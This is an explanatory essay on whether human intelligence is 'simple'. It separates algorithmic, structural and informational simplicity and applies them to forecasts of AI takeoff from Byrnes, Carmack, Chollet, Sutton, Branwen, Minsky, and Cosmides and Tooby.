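# Is human intelligence simple? What the different senses of simplicity imply for AI timelines

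## The question, and the different things "simple" can mean

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often start from a claim about whether human intelligence is simple. If a compact principle accounts for most of what people can do, a few discoveries might let engineers reproduce it, and machines could go from weak to strong quickly. If the mind is a large collection of separate mechanisms, engineers have to reproduce them one by one, and progress should be slow and visible. People who argue this way rarely mean the same thing by "simple", and some apply the word to different things.

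John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named the field, said that human-level AI might require "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 ...", with the project coming after the conceptual breakthroughs. Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010), in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, read this as a claim that a compact theory, something like special relativity, could express the critical parts of human-level intelligence. MIT's Poggio Lab still holds a similar view, that intelligence must rest on fundamental principles as physics rests on conservation laws. Others expected AI to require many more breakthroughs. At a debate between AI's proponents and sceptics in the 1980s, the mathematician Jack Schwartz said that some of these developments might lie "one hundred Nobel prizes away", according to the appendix of Michael Nielsen's online textbook, *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*.

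On the other side, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two of the founders of evolutionary psychology, compared the mind to a Swiss army knife, with many tools that natural selection shaped, each for a particular job. Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer whom Nielsen quotes, wrote of human intelligence that "the trick is that there is no trick". In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (2015), Tooby argued that anyone who wants to make human-like intelligence would gain a great deal from first understanding the human-like intelligences that already exist.

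Forecasters have built on both views. Salamon and colleagues argued that the more "intelligible" intelligence is, the more suddenly human-level AI should arrive. The online essay *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* links the speed of takeoff (the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it) to whether general intelligence is one universal optimiser or an ensemble of narrow ones. "Intelligible" and "compact" refer to different properties, even though both sound like synonyms of "simple", so a forecast that follows from one need not follow from the other.

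### Three senses of simplicity

A thing has *algorithmic simplicity* if a short computer program can produce it. It has *structural simplicity* if it consists of few kinds of parts in a repeated arrangement, however many copies there are. It has *informational simplicity* if it holds few bits in total, including what it has learned.

The "Compact" essay is mostly about structure. It uses "compact" to mean non-composite, which it distinguishes from having a short program. Its example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that has a very short mathematical definition but does not count as compact, presumably because it weighs every computable hypothesis about the world at once.

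Structure is also the hardest of the three to measure. *Simplicity as a Guide to Scientific Metaphysics* points out that one can divide the same system into components in several ways, each suited to different purposes. For example, one can count the wheels in a gearbox as one kind of part or as twelve, and no theorem determines which is right. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a machine, or a brain, and still disagree about how many kinds of part it has.

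### Kolmogorov complexity and the invariance theorem

Algorithmic simplicity does have an exact measure, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin found independently in the mid-1960s. Write the object down as a string of bits, x, and fix a general-purpose computer, U, that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity of x is the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes U output x:

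K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

The string 01 repeated a million times is two million bits long, but a program that prints it needs only a fixed instruction to repeat 01 and about 20 bits to state the number of repetitions. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) notes that the description of such a string grows only with the logarithm of the number of repetitions, whereas a random-looking string may have no description much shorter than itself.

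The definition mentions a particular computer, which looks like a fatal arbitrariness. The *invariance theorem* limits the damage. For any two universal computers U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

*Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004) gives a short proof. All the programming languages are numbered, and when U reads e zeros followed by a 1, it treats the remaining bits as a program in language number e. Any program in that language therefore runs on U with e + 1 extra bits in front of it. So the complexity of x on U exceeds its complexity in the other language by at most e + 1, whatever x is. Applying the argument in both directions gives the two-sided bound. In practical terms, the constant is the length of an interpreter, a program written in one language that runs programs written in another.

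Kolmogorov thought the constant would be small. He expected estimates from different "reasonable" computers to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so that the complexity of *War and Peace* would be, for practical purposes, a single number. The novel has roughly three million characters, and English text carries about one bit per letter, so a difference of a few hundred bits would be about one part in ten thousand of the total.

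The invariance theorem offers no reassurance when the program is short. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to cheat by altering an ordinary universal computer in one respect, so that a very short program makes it run a particular long one. The altered machine is still universal and the theorem still holds, but the string that the long program produces now has a tiny complexity. *LT^2C^2* (2013) states the general point that for any sequence, there is some machine on which that sequence is as simple as possible.

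A three-line script can load a finished language model and hold a conversation, but only because the library and the model file behind it are long. The same issue arises if someone claims that human-level intelligence would fit in a hundred lines of Python. At forty characters a line, that is about 32,000 bits, while the Python interpreter and its standard libraries run to many millions. The claim is strong if the hundred lines call only on general-purpose operations (arithmetic, loops, sorting), but weak if they call on a routine that already does most of the learning. So anyone who claims algorithmic simplicity should name the reference machine and choose it without intelligence in mind.

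Few possible objects have short programs. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) shows this by counting. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−c) programs shorter than n − c bits, and each program outputs at most one string. So fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. A large object with a short program is therefore unusual, and this applies to minds too.

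No program can compute K for every string. If one could, we could write a second program that goes through all strings in order, computes K for each, and outputs the first one whose complexity exceeds some large number B. This second program has to contain B, which takes about 2 log B bits, and some instructions of fixed length, so for large B its total length is less than B bits. It would then output a string whose shortest program is longer than B bits, which is a contradiction. Chaitin sharpened the result by showing that every formal system of mathematics has a threshold, roughly the complexity of the system itself, above which it cannot prove the complexity of any particular string to lie, although all but finitely many strings have complexity above it.

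This asymmetry also affects the dispute about minds. Someone can show that a thing is algorithmically simple by producing a short program for it, but past a certain point no one can prove that a shorter program does not exist. So the sceptic has to argue from counting, from biology or from the record of failed attempts.

Another difficulty is that K measures the complexity of a single string, while many different programs would count as intelligent. The claim that intelligence is algorithmically simple is therefore about the shortest of these programs. The complexity of any one intelligent system, including a human brain, gives only an upper limit on that program's length.

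### Where the senses come apart

The first million digits of pi have great algorithmic simplicity but nothing that looks like structural simplicity. At about 3.3 bits per digit, they take up some 3.3 million bits when written out, but a program of a few lines can generate them all, given about 20 more bits to specify where to stop. The digits show no repeated units or other visible pattern, so someone who didn't know their source would probably take them for noise. This example is a reason to be wary of arguing that something must be complex because it looks complex.

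A telephone directory is the opposite case. Every entry has the same form, a name and then a number, so one page is enough to learn the structure, but the contents do not compress. A seven-digit number that follows no rule carries about 23 bits, so a directory with a million subscribers holds some 23 million bits in its numbers alone. Salamon and colleagues point out that no simple edit to the first half of the Manhattan phone book would produce the thousands of numbers in the second. Structural simplicity shortens the program only where the repeated units are identical, as with the million copies of 01. If the units share a format but differ in content, the program must also include the content of each one.

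A mechanical watch is informationally simple but structurally complex. A competent workshop could build one from a modest set of drawings and a list of materials and tolerances, which together hold far less information than the directory. But the watch contains a mainspring, an escapement, a balance wheel, jewelled bearings and dozens of other parts that do different jobs, and understanding one of them tells you little about the next. A defender of the Swiss army knife view might believe something like this about the core of the mind, and pointing out how few bits the design needs would not refute them.

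None of these examples distinguishes algorithmic from informational simplicity, and the two can hardly differ when a program has no input. If a short program outputs an object without input, the object holds little information, because the program is a complete description of it. With input, a short program can output an object that holds a lot of information. For example, the program "copy whatever you read" is a few characters long, and if it reads the Manhattan phone book, it outputs the Manhattan phone book. Mathematicians write K(x | y) for the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input. When x and y are both the phone book, K(x | y) is nearly zero, while K(x) is very large.

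When someone says that a simple program could produce an adult mind, they usually mean a program that also receives a lifetime of input, but they don't count that input when they call the program simple. Informational simplicity depends on how much information the program and the input contain together.

### The recipe, the learning algorithm and the trained mind

"Human intelligence" can refer to at least three objects, and the question of simplicity arises separately for each.

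One is the recipe that builds the brain, which in people is chiefly the genome. The genome is a program only relative to a machine that can read it, and here a living cell serves as U. In AI, the counterpart is the code that defines a neural network's architecture and sets up its training.

Another is the learning algorithm, the procedure that turns experience into ability. The central procedure in training today's neural networks repeatedly nudges each weight, an adjustable number inside the network, in the direction that reduces the network's errors. Researchers still disagree about what procedure the brain uses and whether it has only one.

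The trained mind is the result: an adult brain with its memories and skills, or the finished weights of an AI model.

The recipe for a mind is far smaller than the trained mind, and the argument in Nielsen's appendix depends on this difference. The genome is far too small to list the brain's hundred trillion or so connections, so it must specify something more like an architecture. Someone who looks at the wiring will conclude that no simple account of intelligence is possible, while someone who looks at the genome will be more hopeful. Both are right, because one is describing the trained mind and the other its recipe.

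Richard Sutton, a machine learning researcher, relies on a similar distinction in his essay "The Bitter Lesson". According to Snehal Patel, Sutton holds that the contents of minds are irredeemably complex, and that researchers should therefore build only the general methods that can find and capture this complexity. Someone who thinks trained minds are this complex can still favor a simple learning algorithm. Sutton and Minsky could agree that an adult mind contains many different mechanisms and still disagree about whether anyone has to design them.

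### Search cost, running cost, and two other confusions

*Search effort* is the work it takes to find a program or a design, and it can be huge even when the result is short. Bédard's notes describe a brute-force method. If you know the length of the shortest program for some string, you can run every program of that length, a few steps at a time, until one halts with the right output. This always works, but it is far too slow to be practical. There are about 10^30 programs of 100 bits, which is only enough to store a dozen characters of text. A computer that tested a billion billion of them every second would need around 40,000 years. Scientists and evolution don't search blindly, because partial successes guide them. But the fact that a program is short doesn't guarantee that partial successes exist.

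McCarthy's Einsteins and Schwartz's Nobel prizes measure how much genius it will take to find a theory of intelligence, not how long the theory will be. A theory could be short even if it takes two Maxwells to find, or very long even if finding it takes no genius at all.

Dessalles (2008), in *SimplicityTheory*, defines a related measure of complexity as the size of the best compression a given observer has produced within a given time. This measure falls as the observer learns more, while K stays the same. Much of what people report as the complexity of intelligence is complexity in this sense, the length of the best account anyone has found so far.

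*Running cost* is the computation a program needs once somebody has it. A program that plays perfect chess by examining every possible continuation fits on a page, but it would not finish its first move in the lifetime of the universe. Salamon and colleagues note that universal learners, algorithms that can in principle learn any computable pattern, also fit easily in a hundred lines of Python but assume unlimited computing power. K ignores running time. Leonid Levin proposed a variant that adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program, so that each doubling of the time counts as much as one more bit of code. Even this penalizes slow programs only lightly, since taking a trillion times longer to run adds only about 40 bits. If a claim that an algorithm is simple is meant to bear on real machines, it has to include the running cost, because hardware is finite and costs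 money.

People also say "simple" when they mean easy to understand. The *Notes to Simplicity* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quote the mathematician Henri Poincaré's complaint that "everyone calls simple what he finds easy to understand, according to his habits". *In defense of epicycles* (Endress, 2022) argues that a notion of simplicity is useful in psychology only if it takes account of the computational machinery people have evolved, both for learning a thing and for using it afterwards. A short program can be harder to understand than a long one. The shortest program for a task tends to look like gibberish, because any regularity left in it would have allowed a shorter one, while a well-organised program a hundred times as long may be easy to follow. The "intelligibility" of Salamon and colleagues leans towards ease of understanding, since they ask whether efficient algorithms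 for general intelligence follow from simple general principles. A short learning algorithm that engineers found by chance and nobody could explain would be algorithmically simple but not intelligible in their sense.

Simplicity is also confused with measurability on a single scale. The writer Kevin Kelly, as The New Atlantis recounts, argues that intelligence is not a single dimension and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which warns about superhuman AI, responds to this argument. It accepts Kelly's premise but rejects his conclusion, because animal intelligence is not a single quantity either and humans still outclass chimpanzees by a wide margin. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* compares intelligence with physical strength.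 Arm strength and leg strength are different, but they go together closely enough that calling someone strong is informative. The supplement and the essay have the stronger argument, because a thing made of many different parts can have a useful overall score. Kelly may also be right that humans lack general-purpose minds, but that is a claim about structure and needs its own evidence.

### Nine separate claims

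Pairing each of the three senses of "simple" with each of the three objects gives nine claims that someone might mean by calling human intelligence simple. Each cell below lists the quantity or fact that would decide one of these claims.

| | Algorithmic simplicity | Structural simplicity | Informational simplicity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Recipe that builds the brain** | Length of the shortest program that could replace the recipe | Number of distinct building instructions, and how often development reuses them | Bits that evolution has stored in the recipe |
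| **Learning algorithm** | Length of the shortest program that learns as well as people do, at a running cost real hardware can bear | Whether one rule operates throughout or many rules each serve their own domain | Bits of knowledge about the world that the learner needs before any experience |
| **Trained mind** | Length of the shortest program that yields the mind, given a lifetime's experience as input | Whether the finished mind consists of repeated units or of many specialised ones | Bits the mind retains, whatever their source |

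Some of these cells limit others. If a recipe builds a brain that learns, one way to write a learning program is to simulate the growth of that brain and let it learn. The shortest program that learns as well as people do is therefore at most as long as the recipe plus the simulator, though the simulator might be very slow. But the learning algorithm could be short even if the recipe is long, because the recipe also has to build lungs, reflexes and a sense of thirst.

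A second limit ties the trained mind to its sources:

K(mind) ≤ K(recipe) + K(experience) + c

Here c is again a constant, and experience includes chance events during development. The inequality gives only an upper bound, since a mind may forget most of what happens to it. It also allows a small recipe to produce a large trained mind if the experience is rich.

The structural column is not linked to the columns beside it in this way. As the watch and the directory show, we can't tell from the number of bits in a genome or a set of weights whether the parts they describe are all alike, so we have to look at the parts.

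## Two views on which the core is simple: an undiscovered algorithm, or a known one made larger

Many forecasters believe in a *simple core*, a compact learning algorithm that accounts for most of general intelligence. They disagree about whether anyone has found it. Some think the brain's algorithm is still unknown, and that whoever works it out will need surprisingly little hardware. Others think engineers already have a good enough algorithm and now mostly need larger networks, more data and more computation.

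### Byrnes's argument from the cortex

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) argues for an undiscovered algorithm. He expects "foom", slang for a sudden leap from unimpressive AI to superintelligence. He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting networks behind today's leading AI systems, lack it. The numbered steps below set out his argument.

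1. The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, is more or less a single learning algorithm that starts from random settings. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with six or so layers. This is structural simplicity, and it concerns the learning algorithm.
2. The design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome, which is rather small. This is informational simplicity, and it concerns the recipe.
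3. One brain design, which evolution has changed little since our ancestors parted from those of chimpanzees, invented farming, science, computers and rockets. None of these resembles a task on the African savannah, so the design can't have contained the skills in advance and must contain a way of acquiring them. This is informational simplicity again, but of the learning algorithm, which needs little knowledge about the world before it starts.
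4. So a compact algorithm exists that accounts for most of general intelligence. This is algorithmic simplicity of the learning algorithm.
5. LLMs don't have this algorithm, and nobody has discovered it yet. No sense of simplicity is involved here.
6. Once somebody discovers it, it will reach human level with very little computation. This is a claim about running cost.

The first premise supports the fourth less than it seems to. If the units are alike, a program for the cortex only has to describe one unit, the wiring between units and the number of copies. But one unit could still be intricate. Byrnes says that researchers have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do, and that the simulations based on them are toys. The genome premise sets an upper limit on complexity, which repetition can't do, and Byrnes falls back on it for readers who doubt that the cortex is uniform.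 Neither premise implies a program anywhere near as short as a hundred lines of Python, which is presumably why he writes "simple(ish)".

Premise 3 is the most persuasive. A person given a new kind of remote-controlled robot will learn to use it within a few hours, without anyone redesigning their brain. Byrnes expects one AI design to figure out each new job in the same way, so that nobody needs to do research and development for each application. Economists expect human engineers to do that work, and people who expect LLMs to become generally intelligent expect AI systems to do it. Byrnes also cites Nicaraguan Sign Language, which children created without a grammatical language to copy. He says an LLM whose training data contained no grammatical language would not start producing one.

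But inventing rockets took a large population and thousands of years of people passing on what they had learned, not a single brain. The premise therefore supports the claim that the human learning algorithm is general, but not the stronger claim that a single copy of it would get very far on its own.

Premise 5 doesn't follow from the first four. A machine might already run a version of the core in a form unlike a cortex, or reach the same abilities in another way. Byrnes's evidence is that in June 2025 no AI could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help, as people sometimes do. He predicts that no further training or surrounding software will change this, but says he isn't arguing for that prediction in the essay. So his expectation of a new method rests mainly on a judgement about LLMs, which someone could reject while accepting everything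 he says about the brain.

Critics object that, with so much money at stake, somebody would have found such an algorithm by now. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare. But he points out that people took a long time to put wheels on suitcases, and that statisticians were confused about causal inference for decades before Judea Pearl and others gave them a simple framework. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. He is right that even a short result can go unfound for a long time. Others suggest that LLMs will discover the next method themselves. Byrnes replies that they will probably help only as code libraries and search engines do.

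### Training on one graphics card

Byrnes guesses that something like one consumer gaming graphics card will be enough to train human-level AI from scratch and to run it at human speed. He also puts this guess as a ratio, with the new kind of AI needing a thousandth of the training computation that developers were using for LLMs in 2022. His reference point is GPT-4, which used about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, so his figure comes to about 2 × 10^22.

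Byrnes expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips, and to finish in a couple of weeks. An H100 does about 10^15 operations a second, so ten of them at full speed would need 2 × 10^6 seconds, or 23 days, which roughly agrees with his estimate. A single gaming card that does 2 × 10^14 operations a second would need about three years. Byrnes suggests "many months" for this case, which would require a compute budget a few times smaller.

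Spread over a twenty-year childhood, 2 × 10^22 operations come to about 3 × 10^13 per second. If a machine learns no more efficiently than a child, the estimate is right only if the brain does about that little useful computation per second. Nobody has measured how much it does. Byrnes says his guess comes largely from his opinions about which computations the brain performs, and he defends it in a separate essay.

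A short algorithm can still require a lot of computation, as the one-page program for perfect chess does, so premise 6 needs its own support. Byrnes points to a 2020 paper on scaling laws, the regular relations between a network's performance and the resources that go into training it. The paper found different curves for transformers (the network design behind nearly all LLMs) and the LSTM, an older design. This shows that the choice of algorithm affects how well a network performs for a given amount of computation, but not that a thousandfold reduction in computation is possible.

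### How many lines of code

John Carmack, the programmer behind the video game *Doom*, has a company, Keen Technologies, that works on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task people can. In an August 2022 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *John Carmack*, he said that the code for AGI would likely be "tens of thousands of lines of code, not millions of lines of code". The Chrome browser has 20 to 30 million lines. He bet that fewer than six key insights were missing and that each would probably fit on the back of an envelope. In Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, from February 2023, he gave a similar estimate of "a few tens of thousands of lines of code", which is little enough for one person to write.

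Carmack also argues from the genome. He says that a person's DNA takes up less than a gigabyte and that the brain's share is around 40 megabytes. The 30,000 lines of code he expects would take up 1.2 megabytes at forty characters a line, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He may be right, because the genome is not tightly coded and a brain does many jobs that an artificial mind could skip. But the genome gives only an upper limit, so it doesn't by itself support an estimate that far below it.

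Current AI programs are already shorter than the one Carmack expects. He notes that the code specific to GPT-3, the image generator Imagen or the protein-folding system AlphaFold runs to thousands of lines, on top of a large framework of supporting software. That count also leaves out the billions of weights that training produces. Carmack describes human intelligence as "a simple program exploited at massive scale", and he says the same of today's AI. He belongs partly to both camps because he thinks that a few ideas are missing and that much of intelligence comes from scale. He largely disagrees with Byrnes about what happens next. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he doesn't believe in fast takeoffs, and he expects AI to pass through stages that resemble an animal and then a toddler with learning disabilities.

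The lowest count comes from François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library and the ARC benchmark, which tests how well AI handles unfamiliar problems. According to Summify's *François Chollet*, a summary of a March 2026 interview, he thinks AGI might turn out to be a codebase of under 10,000 lines that works on a large knowledge base. By the same arithmetic, 10,000 lines is about 3.2 million bits. The count excludes the knowledge base, so he is claiming algorithmic simplicity for the learning algorithm but not informational simplicity for the trained mind.

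Chollet's research lab, Ndea, wants its system to learn by finding the shortest symbolic program that explains the data, rather than by adjusting weights, on the principle that short explanations generalise best. The system can't try every program. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* describes how it instead assembles a program for each problem from a library of reusable building blocks, and adds any new abstractions it discovers to that library. Chollet puts the project's chance of success at 10 to 15 percent.

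Chollet's evidence that LLMs lack something essential has weakened. *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* describes an August 2024 talk in which he attributed their apparent progress in weak areas to superficial, brittle fixes. In the 2026 interview, he accepted that reasoning models had since improved suddenly on the first version of ARC and that AI agents had largely solved the second. He attributes the second result to training on problems with checkable answers, which can make a system more useful without making it better at handling novelty. His argument that a more efficient method must exist is mostly unaffected, because it concerns how much data and computation a system uses, not what it can eventually do.

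### A known method, made larger

The opposing view, that the simple method is already known, draws heavily on Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" (2019). Sutton found the same pattern across seventy years of AI research, in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the subject into their programs, which helped for a while, but then a more general method that could use more computation outperformed those programs. He named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving as computation grows.

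The essay advises researchers on which kinds of method to pursue, and it doesn't claim that LLMs are the last one anybody will need. Sutton himself has put his effort into other methods. In 2023 he joined Carmack's company. In the announcement, Amii's *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023), Carmack described himself and Sutton as "somewhat outside the mainstream". Sutton aims to build long-lived agents there that learn to predict and control what they sense.

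Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, went further in "The Scaling Hypothesis" (2020), written soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3. The strong form of the hypothesis is that once engineers have an architecture they can apply uniformly, as the brain seems to apply its own, they only need to train larger networks on more data. Sophisticated behaviour will then emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on everything the network has to predict. In the weak form, general AI still requires people to invent many separate modules, and computation only helps them search for those modules.

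Branwen's essay also proposes how learning to predict text could lead to understanding. A network can reduce its errors at first by learning which letters and words are common, and then by learning grammar. After that, most of the easy gains are gone. To predict the last line of a detective story or the next step of a proof, it helps to work out who committed the crime or what follows from the previous step. Each further reduction in error is small but depends on more of what we would call understanding. GPT-3 seemed to support this. It had 175 billion weights, compared with 1.5 billion for its predecessor, GPT-2, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. Its basic design was nearly the same as GPT-2's, but it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its input.

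The scaling hypothesis implies both structural simplicity (one architecture throughout) and algorithmic simplicity in the learning algorithm. It doesn't imply that the trained mind is simple, since that mind may need hundreds of billions of weights to store what it has learned.

Jacob Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) had already made a similar argument about the brain. In Cannell's account, a universal learning machine starts with a prior, which makes some models of the world more likely than others from the outset; a utility function, which determines what the machine seeks; and a general procedure for learning from experience. He expects the prior to take up far fewer bits than what the machine later learns. Before it had any experience, such a machine would consist of a small program and a great deal of random noise. He thinks that in humans only the learning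 and reward machinery, a rough initial layout and a small library of simple circuits are innate. He doesn't think all this is tiny, and he warns that practical learners are too complex to reduce to a few lines of mathematics.

Cannell argues that we should expect evolution to have found a short algorithm because short solutions are exponentially easier to find. This is true of blind search, but evolution proceeds through small changes that each have to work, and the design easiest to reach that way need not be the shortest.

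He also reports that many different learning algorithms develop features like those in the cortex when trained on natural sensory data. Cannell calls this a computational proof that the cortex uses one learning algorithm, which is too strong. If many algorithms produce the same features, we can't infer from the features which algorithm the cortex uses, or whether it uses only one. But the result still supports the scaling view, because it suggests that the data matter more than the choice of algorithm. If that were true of reasoning as well as vision, Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm would add little.

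For at least one part of the brain's learning, engineers had the algorithm before neuroscientists recognised it. Sutton and Andrew Barto described temporal-difference learning in the 1980s, years before anyone realised, as Transformer recounts, that the brain's dopamine system works in the same way. In its basic form it fits on one line:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

V(s) is the learner's estimate of how much reward will follow from situation s. The learner receives a reward r, finds itself in a new situation s′, and compares what it now expects with what it expected before. The part in brackets is the surprise, and the learner shifts its old estimate by a fraction α of it. The factor γ makes distant rewards count for less than immediate ones. The rule is an example of a learning algorithm that is short, works in machines and has a counterpart in the brain, but it doesn't explain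 the cortex, where Byrnes thinks the important discovery lies.

### Where the two views part

A commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that LLMs have a simple core too, and that a 30-page guide could convey much of how they work. Thirty pages is about 90,000 characters, and 10,000 lines of code come to 400,000. So the known algorithm is about as short as the ones Chollet and Carmack expect someone to discover, and we can't tell from length which view is right. Cannell and Byrnes have nearly the same picture of the cortex, but Cannell saw the success of neural networks as evidence that simple architectures and general learning were a path to AGI, while Byrnes thinks the cortex runs a different kind of algorithm.

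The two views disagree about how much experience and computation a learner needs. The Transformer article's writer passed her driving test in Florida after 50 hours of supervised practice. Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles on roads and billions more in simulation. If she averaged 30 miles an hour, she drove 1,500 miles, so Waymo's cars have driven more than 100,000 times as far on roads alone. People who expect a new algorithm often rely on comparisons like this.

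The ratio exaggerates the gap, because a 16-year-old has been learning to see, move and anticipate other people since birth. The teenager has had about 90,000 waking hours, and the Waymo fleet has driven for about 6.7 million hours on real roads, which is about 70 times as many. Including the simulated miles would raise that ratio, but Waymo's total also includes all the miles its cars have driven as a working taxi service, and nobody has shown that the system needed all of them to learn. There is still a gap, but it's hard to say how much of it a better algorithm would close.

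Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, suggested in an interview with Transformer that people may be better than machines only at learning things that matter in the human world, not at learning in general, because evolution has given us useful biases about faces and social life. If he is right, some of our efficiency comes from inherited knowledge rather than the core algorithm, and an engineer who copied only the algorithm would get less than Byrnes expects.

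Experiments on what LLM-style networks learn haven't settled the matter either. In 2022 researchers trained a small GPT-style network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or telling it the rules, and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Other researchers later trained transformers on driving directions in New York City. The networks gave nearly flawless directions, but the map implicit in them was full of nonsensical routes and physically impossible streets. Text prediction can evidently produce a model of the world, but it can also produce good answers without one. Both experiments used models far smaller than those now in use, so they are weak evidence about what scale can fix.

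### Who holds each view now

Byrnes estimates that more than 95 percent of people who work on AI alignment, safety and governance see LLMs as on a smooth path to superintelligence. This is his impression, not a survey result, and he adds that many of them would accept, if asked, that important changes in method might come first. By contrast, a survey of the wider field that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025 found that 76 percent of 475 respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Some of them may have changed their minds after seeing the AI of 2026.

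Some prominent researchers have moved away from pure scaling. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI whose early work showed how capable larger networks could be, calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and says the field has returned to an age of research, but with bigger computers. Yann LeCun said while he was Meta's chief AI scientist that scaling LLMs would not lead to human-level AI.

Investors have given such people a great deal of money for projects based on different ideas of what is missing. LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion. His design learns to predict an abstract summary of what will happen next, without irrelevant detail, whereas a conventional generator predicts every word or pixel. A robot using an early version moved unfamiliar objects on command. AMI Labs is one of several companies working on *world models*, systems that learn how the world behaves by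 observing it. Two others, World Labs and Odyssey, have raised $1 billion and $310 million. Odyssey's chief executive compares current world models to GPT-2, which implies that they need far more data, and some start-ups pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras on their foreheads. These companies want to change what the network predicts, but they still rely on scale.

David Silver, who studied under Sutton and led DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), raised over $1 billion in April 2026 for Ineffable Intelligence. He wants to build AI that learns entirely from its own experience. He takes AlphaZero as his example, the 2017 program that taught itself chess without studying human games and beat Stockfish, a leading chess program. Byrnes also uses AlphaZero as his analogy for brain-like AI, but he thinks the central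 algorithm is still missing, whereas Silver is developing a known family of methods.

Unreasonable Labs, which raised $13.5 million in March 2026, has moved furthest from the bitter lesson. Its co-founder Yuan Cao thinks that LLMs can only recombine what they have stored, and he wants to join them to a symbolic system with an evolving graph of concepts. The company says its platform designed a layered lattice like a butterfly's wing when asked for a strong, flexible, light sheet. When the Transformer writer and her editor gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary LLM, it produced a design that looked similar to them, so the example is weak evidence that the symbolic part was necessary.

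Even companies that depend on scaling are hedging. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, to study new architectures. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks existing techniques might reach AGI with some innovation, but he sees about a 50 percent chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

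## The view that intelligence is many parts or much knowledge

Byrnes, Carmack and Branwen all expect a short learning algorithm at the centre of intelligence, though they disagree about whether anyone has written it yet. People who doubt this tend to hold one of two views, which are easy to confuse. On the *many-parts view*, defended by Minsky, Cosmides and Tooby, the mind consists of specialised mechanisms that no single procedure could replace. On the *knowledge view*, a mind is capable because of how much it knows, and its mechanism can be quite ordinary. The best-known defender of this view was Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher who spent nearly four decades building a database of common sense.

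People who hold the many-parts view think the learning algorithm is not structurally simple, and most of them would also deny that a short program could express it. The knowledge view is compatible with a learning algorithm that is simple in both respects, and implies only that the trained mind is not informationally simple. Engineers have many more mechanisms to design if Minsky is right, whereas if Lenat is right, the mechanisms they have may be good enough and most of the work is supplying them with knowledge.

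### A society of specialists

Minsky's view grew out of building a robot with Seymour Papert and their students at MIT in the late 1960s. The robot used cameras to view a structure of children's blocks and a mechanical hand to copy it. Singh (2003) reports in *Examining the Society of Mind* that the robot could rarely make out an object's shape by vision alone, so it also needed knowledge about which objects it was likely to see. The builders wrote hundreds of small programs and concluded that no single method was adequate even for stacking blocks.

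Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* (1986) extends this to people. Its basic unit is the agent, a component about as complicated as a subroutine and not intelligent by itself. The most common kind of agent, the K-line, switches on a particular set of other agents. A K-line can record which agents were active when someone solved a problem and reactivate them when a similar problem comes up. Other agents suppress lines of thought that have failed before. In the section *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, Minsky attributes the power of intelligence to this diversity, because a mind with many imperfect methods can switch to another when one fails.

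In *Minds Are Simply What Brains Do*, Minsky wrote that a full account of the brain would have to describe "perhaps a hundred different sorts of computers", joined by thousands of bundles of connections. Whether this rules out algorithmic simplicity depends on how long each description is. If each sort of computer took 1,000 lines of code, all hundred would take 100,000 lines, about three times what Carmack expects for AGI, and the wiring would add more. So Minsky could be right about the structure even if the whole program were shorter than a web browser.

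Cosmides and Tooby, in *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, reach a similar position from biology. They distinguish *dedicated intelligence*, which is good design for a fixed set of problems, from *improvisational intelligence*, which can also exploit new or passing conditions. Animals have much dedicated intelligence. A desert ant that has wandered far for food walks straight home, because it has kept a running sum of its movements. A male mouse often kills pups that aren't his, which makes their mother fertile again sooner. But mating starts a timer in his brain that counts the days of a typical pregnancy, and he stops killing pups several days before his own could be born.

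Cosmides and Tooby think people have hundreds of such programs, for choosing mates, avoiding incest, learning grammar, detecting deception and so on. They reason that these problems have different solutions. Someone choosing a mate has to compare people on qualities such as health and kindness, while someone looking for a cheat has to check whether a person took a benefit without paying for it. A procedure good at one task would be little use for the other.

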